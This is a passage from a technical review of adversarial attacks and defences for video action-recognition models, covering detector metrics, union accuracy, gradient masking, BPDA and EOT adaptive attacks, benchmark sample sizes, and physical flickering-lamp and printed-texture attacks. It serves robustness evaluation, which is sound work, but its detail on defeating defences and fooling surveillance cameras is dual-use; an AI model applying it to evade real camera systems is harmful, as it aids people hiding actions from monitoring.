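The VLAD paper describes its detector as having a high true positive rate and a very low false positive rate but reports only AUC, which doesn't determine either. A detector with an AUC of 0.911 might catch 82% of attacks with no false alarms, or it might catch fewer than 6% at a false positive rate of 1% if the highest-scoring clean clips were evenly mixed with the attacked ones.

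The difference matters a lot when attacks are rare. Suppose one clip in a thousand is attacked, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 clips, it would flag 90 of the 100 attacked ones and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged clips would have been attacked.

*PAT* (2021), a detector that examines frames one by one, limits false alarms by flagging a video only if at least three frames look attacked. If 1% of clean frames triggered the detector independently, a third of clean 40-frame clips would contain at least one such frame, but fewer than 1% would contain three. However, the rule can miss an attack on one or two frames even if the detector spots every altered frame. PAT's AUC was 0.942 on a mix of sparse and dense attacks.

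VLAD would probably do worse in use than in its test, which included only clean videos that the classifier had labelled correctly and attacked videos that it had labelled wrongly. When the classifier mislabelled a clean video, it would also disagree with CLIP, and VLAD would wrongly report an attack. The test also included no rectangle or border attacks.

None of the attacks targeted CLIP, although Mumcu and Yilmaz acknowledge that an attack on both the classifier and CLIP could succeed. An attacker would choose one wrong action and raise its probability in both models at once. This is harder than fooling the classifier alone, but the successful attacks on pretrained encoders described earlier suggest it is feasible.

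### After the alarm

Even a perfect detector doesn't identify the action in an attacked clip. If the detector rejects the clip and nobody checks the footage, an attacker who wanted to hide an action from an automatic camera system has still succeeded. An attacker could also trigger so many alarms that nobody has time to check them. On a video-sharing site, sending flagged uploads to a human reviewer may be good enough if false alarms are rare.

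VLAD could fall back on CLIP's label, but the system would then be only as accurate and robust as CLIP. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (Jia, Wei and Cao, 2019) describes another option, which is to detect attacked clips and then clean them. The method looks for inconsistencies between neighbouring frames, then applies one denoiser within frames and another across time. Clean clips that are not flagged skip the denoisers and so are not degraded by them. Wang and colleagues note, however, that the defences were tested only against black-box attacks. An attacker with full access could succeed with a perturbation that either avoids detection or survives the denoising.

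## Measuring robustness across attack types

A model's measured accuracy under attack is an upper limit on its robustness, because a better attack might lower it. If the attacks tested are weak, that limit can be far above the model's true robustness. Averaging accuracy across attack types can also hide the type on which the model does worst.

### Mean and union accuracy

Suppose a test has n clips and a set A of conditions, which are no attack and each attack type in turn. Let c<sub>a</sub>(X) be 1 if the model labels clip X correctly under condition a, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

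$$\text{mean}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_a(X_j),\qquad \text{union}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}c_a(X_j)$$

The minimum is 1 only for a clip that the model labels correctly under every condition.

MultiBN with its selector scored 74.2% on clean videos, 44.6% under PGD, 58.6% under ROA, 44.3% under AF and 53.7% under SPA. Lo and Patel published the mean of these five scores, 55.1%. The mean over the four attacks alone is 50.3%. Including clean accuracy raises the mean even more for weak models. The undefended network has a mean of 20.6%, but 17.8 points of that come from clean videos, and its union accuracy is zero.

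Based on the five figures alone, union accuracy could be anywhere from zero to the lowest of them, 44.3%. The measured value was 34.8%. If failures under the five conditions were independent, union accuracy would be 0.742 × 0.446 × 0.586 × 0.443 × 0.537, or about 5%.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because a clip that the model mislabels without an attack will usually stay mislabelled under one. Suppose that the model labels a clip correctly under attack only if it is among the 74.2% it gets right without one, and that the attacks are independent within that group. Union accuracy would then be about 15%, still less than half the measured value, so the same videos tend to fail under several attacks.

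Mean accuracy and union accuracy can also rank defences in opposite orders. The network trained only on ROA has a higher mean than AVG, 47.1% against 45.3%, but its union accuracy is 7.9% against AVG's 17.3%. The mean would be the better guide if all five conditions were equally common, but there's no particular reason to expect that. Union accuracy is more appropriate when the attacker can choose which attack to use.

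Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also recommend finding the worst attack for each input before averaging. Averaging first and then picking the worst attack would give MultiBN 44.3%, which is almost ten points too high. Adding an attack can only lower union accuracy, so two union figures are comparable only if they cover the same attacks at the same budgets.

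Random defences need extra care because they can fail by chance. A shuffling defence that labels a clip correctly on 95% of random draws will label it correctly in all of five separate tests only 77% of the time, even if none of the attacks has any effect. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) describes this problem for a defence that can reject inputs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied a stricter count to two random defences, treating an attack as successful only if the model mislabelled the same altered input ten times out of ten.

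### How a weak attack inflates a score

Kinfu and Vidal derived a rule for PGD's step size from the loss at each combination of step size and number of steps. They found the best step size for budgets ε from 1 to 12 on the 0-to-255 scale (about 1.8 for a budget of 8) and fitted a straight line to the results, which gave a step size of about 0.2(ε + 1).

Dividing the budget ε by this step size gives 5ε/(ε + 1), which rises from 2.5 at a budget of 1 to about 4.6 at a budget of 12. Rounded up, this is the number of steps a pixel needs to reach its limit if it always moves in the same direction. Lo and Patel tested MultiBN with a budget of 4, at which a pixel needs four steps, so their five-step attacks had little room to correct a step in the wrong direction.

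The rule is based on one network and on faint noise over the whole frame. Adversarial training for ten epochs widened the range of step sizes that worked well, but the old best value still worked well. For an opaque patch with a budget of 255, the rule would give a step size of about 51, which is far outside the range that Kinfu and Vidal measured.

Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps on still images, depending on how many the attack needed to converge. Carlini and colleagues suggest a simple check, which is to double the number of steps and see whether the attack succeeds more often. Lo and Patel varied the number of steps and MultiBN stayed ahead of AVG, but a defence can stay ahead while both accuracies are still falling. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) found that most attacks overestimate robustness even with many iterations,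 and criticised the usual practice of giving every image the same number, since some images are harder to attack than others.

PGD can also miss stronger perturbations, because it climbs from one starting point and may stop at a local maximum. Restarting it from several random points helps, particularly against models trained for robustness, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an adversarially trained CIFAR10 model kept 57.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD without restarts. An outside evaluation with 1,000 restarts measured 52.9%, but it used only 1,000 images, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

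Patch attacks also require a search over position. A 30 × 30 rectangle fits into a 112 × 112 frame in 83 × 83 = 6,889 places. If a rectangle would fool the model in a tenth of them, one random try succeeds 10% of the time, ten tries succeed at least once 65% of the time, and a full search always succeeds. Lo and Patel chose one random position per frame. Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained two cooperating agents to find the most sensitive region of a video, one searching in space and the other in time. Their attack aims for small perturbations, but the same kind of search could be used to place a patch.

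### Signs of gradient masking

More steps and restarts don't help if the gradient itself is useless. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes. An operation such as rounding has no useful gradient, a random defence gives a different gradient each time, and a long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. Video compression, frame shuffling and diffusion purification could each cause one of these problems. The paper lists five warning signs:

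- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- The attack doesn't reach 100% success even when the budget is unlimited.
- Random search finds successful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

All five are things that can't happen if the gradient attack works properly. A white-box attacker, for instance, could always use the black-box perturbation instead. (VideoPure's higher accuracy against an informed attacker is suspicious for the same reason.)

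If perturbations computed on a different network lower accuracy more than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack is too weak to give a reliable measure of robustness. This happened with thermometer encoding, a defence for still images that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer, so a tiny change usually leaves the row as it was. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR10 under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% under perturbations computed on a different network. A better attack by Athalye and colleagues lowered accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training alone gives about 50%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust.

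Lo and Patel checked MultiBN for all of these signs except random search and found none. For example, accuracy fell to zero when the attack budget was unlimited. But Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not catch every case.

### Getting a usable gradient

The attack that defeated thermometer encoding was BPDA, which computes the gradient as if the preprocessing had changed nothing. For a preprocessing step g in front of a classifier f, the approximation is

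$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 113, 114 and 115 all become 128, so the true gradient at 114 is zero. BPDA computes the classifier's gradient at 128 and applies it to the original 114. If this gradient points towards a darker pixel, three steps of 1 lower the value to 111, which the defence rounds to 96, so changing the pixel by 3 changes the classifier's input by 32.

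If treating rounding as "no change" is a poor approximation, the attacker can use any smooth function that resembles the preprocessing step. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced the sharp jumps between zero and one with gradual slopes. The resulting gradient is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD, and a poor substitute function can make the gradient point the wrong way.

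EOT deals with randomness by averaging the gradient over n draws. If F<sub>k</sub> is the defended model with the random choices of draw k, the attacker uses

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla_{\delta}\,L\big(F_k(X+\delta),\,y\big)$$

If a defence shuffles frames, the attacker passes the gradient at each position back to the frame copied there, then averages the gradients over the random shuffles.

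Hwang and colleagues suggested that there are too many possible orders for EOT to cover. Xie and colleagues made a similar argument for an earlier defence, which randomly resizes and pads images, and called a stronger attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce that defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. EOT does not need to cover every possible draw, because an average over a sample can be accurate even if the sample includes only a tiny share of the possibilities. Ten draws per step were enough against another defence, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

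### Designing an adaptive attack

BPDA and EOT are now standard, but applying them mechanically isn't enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to defeat, at least partly, all thirteen defences they examined, although almost all of the original papers had included adaptive attacks. The original tests had often reused an attack that worked on an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

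One of the thirteen defenses was *ME-Net* (2019), which hides random parts of an image and reconstructs them. The paper carefully varied the attack's step size, used several restarts, and counted an image as correct only if no restart succeeded. More restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points, but the attack turned out to be the wrong one to test with.

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest possible attack on the whole defence, including any preprocessing, and adding complexity only when that fails. If the defence depends on one component, the attacker should concentrate on it. They also recommend using a consistent loss, meaning that a higher loss always corresponds to a stronger attack. The combined loss in the adaptive attack on MultiBN isn't consistent, because an error by the selector can raise it while the classifier still predicts the right action.

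A different goal can make the attack easier. To get past a detector, for example, the attacker can perturb the input until its features at some inner layer match those of an unaltered clip of another action, and so look like those of a normal video. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many detectors for still images, and it would be a natural test for AdvIT and VLAD.

If gradients still don't help, an attacker can try methods that only query the model. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least one that uses the model's scores and one that uses only its labels. These should normally do worse than gradient attacks, so if they do better, the gradients are probably misleading. But randomness in a defence can defeat query methods too.

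The attacker's computing time shouldn't count as protection. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence isn't more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. This makes video defences hard to test, because a purifier may take several seconds per clip and an attack may have to run it thousands of times. An attacker with one clip to alter probably has time for that, even though a researcher may not.

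### How many videos a test needs

Long computations tempt researchers to test on few videos. If a model labels a share p of n independent videos correctly, the 95% interval around that share is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 videos and an accuracy of 75%, the square root is 0.043 and the interval extends about 8.5 points either way.

| Number of videos | 95% interval at 75% accuracy |
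|---|---|
| 30 | ± 15.5 points |
| 100 | ± 8.5 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.7 points |
| 3,783 (UCF-101 test split) | ± 1.4 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many videos. The last row is somewhat optimistic, because clips from the same UCF-101 group aren't fully independent.

Comparisons between two defences can be more precise if both are tested on the same videos, because only the videos on which they disagree matter. Suppose one defence is seven points ahead on 100 videos. If it correctly labels seven videos that the other gets wrong, and the other never succeeds where it fails, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. If it is right on 15 videos that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 8 that the other gets right, the lead is still seven points, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Papers rarely report these counts,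 so readers usually can't tell the two cases apart.

### VCR-Bench

Plinskiy and colleagues released VCR-Bench in 2026 to test video classifiers, attacks and defences with the same procedure. It includes code for 30 classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences. The published experiments use 100 randomly selected Kinetics-400 videos and an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with 20 iterations for white-box attacks and 200 for black-box ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent for six defences under five of the attacks, averaged over classifiers.

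| Defence | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Korhonen | StAdv | Zhang, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 7.8 | 9.2 | 67.0 | 3.8 |
| Cropping and resizing | 9.2 | 16.1 | 56.0 | 71.4 | 6.8 |
| Flipping | 5.5 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 66.6 | 4.1 |
| Gaussian blur | 5.2 | 9.5 | 34.7 | 61.8 | 4.4 |
| Rotation | 14.0 | 22.5 | 58.0 | 63.5 | 8.0 |
| Frame shuffling | 5.3 | 8.8 | 24.9 | 67.2 | 3.6 |
| Median over neighbouring frames | 3.8 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 61.8 | 2.9 |

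I-FGSM is almost the same as PGD but without the random starting point, and MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM. StAdv moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. The other two are adapted from attacks on models that rate image quality. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look.

Under I-FGSM, shuffling raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and rotation, the best of the six defences, reaches only 14.0%. The last column limits the average union accuracy over the classifiers to at most 8.0% for any of these defences.

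It is harder to tell how many of these results come from adaptive attacks. In VCR-Bench, an adaptive attack queries the classifier with the defence in place, while a non-adaptive attack is developed on the undefended classifier and tested against the defence only at the end. Plinskiy and colleagues say that they report adaptive results wherever a defence is differentiable or an approximation exists, and mark the others as non-adaptive. None of the defence results are marked non-adaptive, so by that rule all of them should be adaptive.

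The 5.3% for shuffling fits this reading. In earlier tests, shuffling kept most of a model's accuracy against ordinary PGD but lost nearly all of it when the attack took the defence into account. The paper doesn't mention averaging over random draws with EOT, which might lower the figures for any defences with random settings. Athalye and colleagues found that random cropping and resizing gave no protection on still images against EOT, so the 56.0% in the table may overstate robustness.

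Another set of results compares 19 classifiers by their average accuracy across all the attacks. TAdaFormer, a transformer that adapts its processing to each moment of the video, does best at 40.4%. R(2+1)D, a convolutional network that handles space and time in separate steps, does worst at 10.8%. The other 17 score between 18.5% and 28.6%. With 100 videos, each figure could be off by up to about eight points, so most of the differences among these 17 are too small to rank them reliably. Clean accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. UniFormerV2 has the highest clean accuracy, 86.7%, but falls to 27.0% under attack, slightly below TSN, whose clean accuracy is 67.8%.

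Plinskiy and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each model combines evidence across frames. That is plausible for TAdaFormer, but one outlier is weak evidence. Attacks on TAdaFormer also averaged 18.9 iterations, compared with 11 to 16 for all but one of the other models, so the limit of 20 may have stopped some of them too early. Raising the limit to 40 would test this.

The averages of around 25% also make the classifiers look safer than they are. Without a defence, accuracy was 67.0% under StAdv and 65.0% under one of the Zhang attacks, but between 3.8% and 9.2% under the other five attacks in the defence results. Most of the average therefore comes from two ineffective attacks. The paper also describes the attacks on the 19 classifiers as targeted, which normally means they aim for one particular wrong label. That is harder than producing any wrong label, so untargeted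 attacks might lower accuracy further.

The gaps in the benchmark matter more to a defender who worries about several attack types. None of its 14 attacks uses a patch, a border or a flickering light, and its listed defences are all preprocessing or purification methods, so they include no adversarially trained models. The benchmark includes code for VideoPure but no defence results for it, so it provides no independent check of the robustness that Jiang and colleagues claim. MultiBN and VCR-Bench can't be compared on the evidence so far because they share neither a dataset nor a budget.

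### Holding out whole attack types

A claim about unforeseen attacks needs a test in which the attack really is unlike anything in training. The following procedure combines the checks above with the lessons from the transfer results between attack types:

1. Group the attacks by which pixels and frames they change and by how they change them. If training on one attack gives much of the protection against another, they belong together. ROA and AF would share a group, as would PGD and SPA.
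2. Keep one whole group out of training. Choose every setting of the defence, including selector temperatures and detection thresholds, without running any attack from that group.
3. Give the attacker full knowledge of the finished defence. "Unforeseen" describes what the defender knew during training, and it is no reason to use a weaker attack.
4. Tune every attack on every defended model. Try several step sizes, double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, restart from random points, and search for the best position for a patch.
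5. Keep the unaltered clip and all perturbations from simpler or transferred attacks as candidates, as long as they fit the budget. Count a clip as correct only if the model withstands every candidate. This rules out accuracies above the clean level, which several video papers report.
6. Report clean accuracy, accuracy under each attack, and union accuracy with and without the held-out group. Give the number of videos and publish the results for each one.
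7. Repeat the whole procedure with each of the other groups held out.

Holding out each attack group in turn takes the most computation, since every group requires another round of adversarial training. This rotation matters because results can depend heavily on which attacks the researcher holds out. Even a full rotation covers only digital attacks, so it doesn't replace tests with a camera.

A model trained on the held-out attack serves as a reference point. Training on AF raised accuracy under AF from 1.6% to 80.5%. MultiBN reached 44.3% without training on AF, which is 54% of that gain. For SPA, it achieved 74% of the corresponding gain. Networks trained on a single attack did better on both, with ROA training achieving 66% of the gain on AF and PGD training achieving 96% on SPA. MultiBN offers both kinds of protection at once but transfers somewhat less well to each held-out attack.

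The flickering attack in Kinfu and Vidal's experiment is closer to a real hold-out, because none of their four training attacks shifts the colour of whole frames. Adaptive sampling raised accuracy under flickering from 42.3% to 53.1%, compared with gains of 60 to 80 points on the attacks used in training. Their generator with adversarial training reached 58.1%. With 100 videos, an 11-point difference between two independent results could easily be chance, and we can't say more without the results for each video.

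A stricter test of MultiBN would train it on PGD and SPA and hold out ROA and AF. The networks trained on PGD or SPA alone labelled at most 5.0% of videos correctly under ROA and 0.7% under AF, so there is little reason to expect MultiBN's normalisation branches to make it robust to either attack.

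## Physical attacks and how far defences carry over to them

Every accuracy figure so far comes from an attack that edits a video file. In a physical attack, someone changes the scene, for instance with a printed pattern or a lamp, and a camera records the result. Physically realisable attacks such as ROA and AF also edit the file, but they imitate something that could be in the scene.

Wu and colleagues choose the term "physically realizable" because they simulate stickers on digital images and ignore whether the stickers would print well or work from several viewpoints. However, they then use it interchangeably with "physical". Lo and Patel distinguish the two terms, defining a physically realisable attack as the digital representation of a physical one. MultiBN's results on ROA and AF therefore measure robustness to digitally edited videos.

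### What the camera changes

An attacker who edits a file can set the exact numbers the network receives. With a printed pattern, the printer, the room's lighting, the camera's lens and sensor, and the compression algorithm all alter the pattern before it reaches the network. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) describes most of these difficulties and adds that people bend and turn as they move, so a pattern on a shirt distorts in ways that a pattern on a traffic sign doesn't. A surveillance system may also film the same person with several different cameras.

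The same effects cause different problems for a printed pattern and for a flickering lamp:

| Effect | On a printed pattern | On a flickering lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Tilts and stretches the pattern | Little effect |
| Distance | Shrinks the pattern and removes detail | Weakens the light on surfaces far from the lamp |
| Exposure | Makes the pattern lighter or darker | Automatic exposure may cancel slow changes |
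| Colour response | Shifts the colours | Lets red light register as partly green, and so on |
| Motion blur | Smears fine detail | Little effect |
| Compression | Removes fine detail | Little effect |
| No synchronisation | No effect, since the pattern never changes | The flicker starts at an unknown point in the clip |

Distance and motion blur can severely degrade an attack pattern. Doubling the camera's distance shrinks a pattern from 30 pixels wide to 15, leaving a quarter of its area. If a hand moves at 2 metres per second and the shutter stays open for a fiftieth of a second, a pattern on the hand smears across 4 centimetres in every frame. Nguyen and colleagues say that such conditions quickly weaken faint noise, but they also describe a 2016 experiment in which Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images and photographed them with a phone. An image classifier still mislabelled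 a large fraction of them.

Lo and Patel's versions of ROA and AF omit all seven effects. PGD sets colour values directly in the 112 × 112 frames, and the attacker knows which 40 frames the network will receive. ROA's rectangle moves to a random place in each frame, and its pattern can change completely from one frame to the next. ROA can therefore set 108,000 colour values over 40 frames, while a printed sticker with the same resolution has only 30 × 30 × 3 = 2,700, which have to work in every frame.

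A defence that resists ROA may still fail against a real sticker, even though most of these omissions make the simulated attack stronger than a real one. ROA's rectangle jumps about, which hardly anything in a real scene does, so a 3D network could learn to discount whatever jumps, and MultiBN's selector could learn to recognise ROA by the jumps. A sticker that moved smoothly with its object would lack this cue. Testing the trained models on rectangles that follow an object would show how much this matters, without any filming.

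### Occlusion training on still images

The best evidence that training on rectangles helps against real objects comes from still images. In Wu and colleagues' face recognition test, the network had to tell ten people apart, and the attacker could change only the pixels inside a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered 6.5% of the picture. Against strong versions of this attack, accuracy was under 40% with PGD training and under 20% with randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an image many times and takes the most common label. The most robust of the PGD-trained models also fell below 70% on unaltered faces.

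ROA training protected the network much better. Training with rectangles of 100 × 50 pixels worked about as well as training with 70 × 70 pixels, as long as PGD ran for enough steps inside them.

The shape did matter on stop signs, where training on 7 × 7 squares worked significantly better than training on 10 × 5 rectangles, in images of 32 × 32 pixels. Against simulated stickers, randomised smoothing reached slightly over 60% accuracy, while ROA training reached roughly 90%. A faster version of ROA training, which tries the rectangle only where the gradient is largest, reached about 85%. ROA training lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic signs only slightly, from 98.7% to about 95%.

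These tests used real photographs of faces and signs, but the glasses and stickers were added digitally rather than printed and photographed in place. Wu and colleagues argue that their results are a lower bound on robustness to real physical attacks, because a real attacker also has to cope with problems such as changing viewpoints.

This argument is reasonable for the same sticker photographed under the same conditions, if the simulated attack was close to the strongest possible one. It is less convincing for a system in use, partly because an attacker doesn't have to use a sticker. Poor light and blur also hinder the classifier as well as the attacker. If they cut accuracy on unattacked signs from 95% to 80%, accuracy on attacked signs could fall well below the 90% measured on clean digital images.

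### The flickering attack

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) describes an attack that uses light. The attack adds one colour shift to each frame, the same for every pixel. Each shift consists of three numbers (red, green and blue), so a 90-frame clip needs only 270. PGD would separately change each of the about 13.5 million colour values in the same clip at 224 × 224 pixels.

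Pony and colleagues find the 270 numbers by minimising

$$\lambda\left(\beta_1 D_1(\delta)+\beta_2 D_2(\delta)\right)+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell\left(F(X_n+\mathrm{Roll}(\delta,\tau_n)),\,y_n\right)$$

The loss ℓ falls as the network's confidence in the correct action drops, and reaches zero once a wrong action scores higher than the correct one by a chosen margin. D<sub>1</sub> penalises the size of the shifts. D<sub>2</sub> penalises shifts that change greatly from one frame to the next or suddenly reverse. The weights λ, β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> set how much each penalty counts.

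Roll moves the pattern forward by τ frames and wraps the end round to the beginning. In the simpler versions of the attack, τ is zero. In the time-invariant version, τ is random for each video and training step, so the pattern has to work wherever it starts. A lamp can then loop the pattern without being synchronised with the camera.

Size alone does not reliably predict what a person will notice. For one clip of a juggler, minimising only the size gave a pattern with an average shift of 2.97% of the pixel range and an average frame-to-frame change of 4.84%. Minimising only the roughness gave an average shift of 7.45% and an average frame-to-frame change of 2.20%. The second pattern's shifts are two and a half times as large, so it would count as the bigger attack under an L-infinity budget, but according to Pony and colleagues it is less noticeable.

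The table gives results for I3D on Kinetics-400. The fooling rate is the share of videos that the attack makes the network mislabel, excluding videos the network gets wrong without the attack.

| Pattern made for | Fooling rate (%) | Average shift (% of pixel range) | Average change between frames (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular video | 100 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| All videos of one action | 90.2 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
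| Any video (universal) | 93.0 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| Any video, any starting point | 83.1 | 18.0 | 14.0 |

Without synchronisation, the attacker loses about ten points, which is surprisingly little. Not knowing the video is a greater handicap, because the shifts then have to be about 15 times as large.

An undefended network is quite sensitive to strong flashing, even when the flashes are random. With every shift limited to 20% of the pixel range, random flickering fooled I3D on 32% to 48% of videos, depending on how the random values were drawn. The optimised pattern fooled it on 93.0%, roughly two to three times as many. A pattern made for one network also worked on others. At the same limit, a pattern computed on R(2+1)D fooled the related network R3D on 74.6% of videos, compared with 90.3% for one computed on R3D itself.

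### How flickering compares with the PGD budget

Lo and Patel trained MultiBN's Lp-bounded branch with PGD that could change each colour value by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, or 1.6% of the pixel range. The universal flicker shifts values by an average of 15.5%, or about 40, which is almost ten times that limit. This ratio understates the difference because it compares the flicker's average change with PGD's maximum.

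PGD training could well help against the tailored flicker, whose average shift is 1.0%. If its largest shift also stayed below 1.6%, it would be a perturbation that PGD could already generate during training. But the attacker must know the video in advance to tailor the flicker, and someone with a lamp in a room usually doesn't. At a limit of 5%, the universal version fooled I3D on only 26.2% of videos, and at 1.6% it would presumably fool it on fewer. PGD training therefore covers the flicker strengths at which a universal lamp attack is weakest.

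Flickering doesn't resemble ROA either, because it changes the whole frame. Lo and Patel did not test MultiBN against flickering, so it is unknown which of its branches, if any, would resist it.

### The lamp demonstration

Pony and colleagues also carried out the attack in a room, with a colour-changing LED bulb and a camera recording 25 frames per second. The digital pattern includes negative shifts, and a lamp can't emit negative light, so they set the bulb's normal brightness to about half its maximum. They also corrected for the difference between the bulb's colours and the camera's response, and smoothed the pattern because a bulb takes time to brighten and dim.

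In one version, the researchers recorded the scene, computed a flicker pattern for that recording and played it through the lamp in a similar scene with different clothes and positions. I3D's label changed from "ironing" to "drawing" while the lamp was flickering and returned to the correct label afterwards. Both changes lagged because the network classifies the latest 90 frames, which take 3.6 seconds to fill at this frame rate. The other version used a universal pattern and needed no knowledge of the scene, but people in the room could see the flicker.

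The demonstration consists of example videos with no success rate, so it shows that a lamp can fool an action classifier but not how often. The 83.1% for the time-invariant pattern is a digital result and may be too high for a real lamp. Light brightens a surface in proportion to how much the surface reflects, rather than adding the same amount to each pixel, so the effect is closer to the multiplicative attack described earlier.

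This difference could make a defence look far better when tested on digitally altered clips than on filmed attacks. Suppose a system subtracts each frame's average colour before classifying the clip. A digital flicker adds the same shift to every pixel in a frame and to the frame's average, so the subtraction removes it except where pixel values were clipped at their minimum or maximum.

In a scene that is half white wall, with a pixel value of 200, and half dark jacket, with a value of 30, the average is 115, and subtracting it gives +85 and −85. If a lamp makes everything 20% brighter and the camera records light proportionally, the values become 240 and 36, with an average of 138. Subtracting the average now gives +102 and −102, so part of the flicker remains. Dividing by the average would work better, but only if the lamp lit the whole scene evenly. The subtraction method would get a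 nearly perfect score if it were tested only on edited files.

### Defences against digital flickering

Kinfu and Vidal left flickering attacks out of training, so their digital tests measure how far protection against other attacks carries over to flickering. The last two columns give the share of the undefended network's lost accuracy that each defence recovered.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under flickering (%) | Loss recovered, flickering | Loss recovered, other four attacks |
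|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 | 42.3 | – | – |
| Video compression | 92.6 | 40.3 | −4% | 0% to 54% |
| Adaptive sampling | 92.6 | 53.1 | 21% | 70% to 86% |
| 3D APE-GAN | 92.7 | 55.3 | 26% | 65% to 82% |
| Generative adversarial training | 79.3 | 58.1 | 31% | 87% to 93% |

Training on the other four attacks recovers most of the accuracy lost to those attacks but less than a third of the accuracy lost to flickering. Even that may overstate the recovery. The test used only 100 videos, so chance could explain every gain except the 15.8 points from generative adversarial training, and the attacker in that test did not take the generator into account. Generative adversarial training also has lower clean accuracy, so flickering lowers its accuracy by only 21 points, compared with about 40 for adaptive sampling.

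Kinfu and Vidal's flickering attack was also fairly mild. It left the undefended network with 42.3% accuracy, whereas Pony and colleagues' tailored patterns fooled I3D on every video and R(2+1)D on 93.0%. Either Kinfu and Vidal used weaker settings or their network is harder to fool with flickering. A stronger flicker could lower all the results used for the fourth column, including those of the defended models.

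The defences transfer poorly to flicker because it changes every pixel in every frame. Masked PGD and the border attack leave most of the picture unchanged, and the frame saliency attacks concentrate on fine changes in selected frames, so a network can learn to rely on the parts that are still clean. Compression doesn't help against flicker because it discards fine detail, and a uniform colour shift has none.

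The natural remedy would be to add flickering attacks to the training mix, and generating each one requires finding only three values per frame. This might protect a network against attacks made with lamps, but results on flickering would no longer be evidence of how well the defence handles unforeseen attacks.

### A printed texture on film

More recent work has put printed patterns in front of the camera. In *Across Viewpoints and Time*, Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026) design a single texture, print it, stick it to an object and film people using that object. The texture has to work for different actions and for camera movements that the attacker can't control.

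To design it, they simulate how the texture would look in each frame of many existing videos:

$$\tilde{x}_t=(1-M_t)\odot x_t+M_t\odot W_{H_t}(\delta)$$

x<sub>t</sub> is the original frame and δ is the flat texture. W<sub>H<sub>t</sub></sub> draws the texture with the right position, size, tilt and perspective for frame t, and the mask M<sub>t</sub> hides any part that a hand or another object covers. The same δ appears in all frames, as it would on a real sticker, whereas ROA allows the texture to change from frame to frame.

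A change to the texture that strengthens the attack on one video may weaken it on another. Xia and colleagues therefore first train the texture to move the network's internal features for all the videos towards a common region, away from those of the unaltered clips. They then train it to cause wrong labels.

The action recognition tests used Something-Something V2, a dataset of simple actions with everyday objects. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of correct labels that became wrong, on videos not used in the design. The textures in these tests are still digital.

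| Model | Plain black texture (%) | Random texture (%) | Optimised texture (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA2-L | 5.6 | 4.9 | 34.7 |
| VideoMAE-B | 10.8 | 1.8 | 17.7 |
| InternVideo2 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 25.7 |

The plain textures are a useful control because covering part of an object can change its label even if the texture wasn't designed to do so. On VideoMAE-B, plain black alone accounts for more than half of the effect.

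Simulating the camera's movement made the attack much more effective. In a related task, predicting the next action in kitchen videos, a texture designed for a fixed spot in the middle of the picture succeeded against V-JEPA2-L on 10.9% of held-out videos, compared with 26.1% for the full method. A defender who tested only with the fixed version would think the model much safer than it is.

Xia and colleagues tested physical attacks by filming real objects with printed textures on them. The table compares these results with those for textures drawn digitally into real-world recordings. Both sets of attacks target V-JEPA2-L. The simpler texture is made using EOT over possible views, without the feature-alignment step.

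| Task and texture | Drawn digitally (%) | Printed and filmed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the action, EOT | 21.2 | 23.1 |
| Recognising the action, full method | 25.8 | 28.2 |
| Predicting the next action, EOT | 29.7 | 28.6 |
| Predicting the next action, full method | 32.4 | 32.1 |

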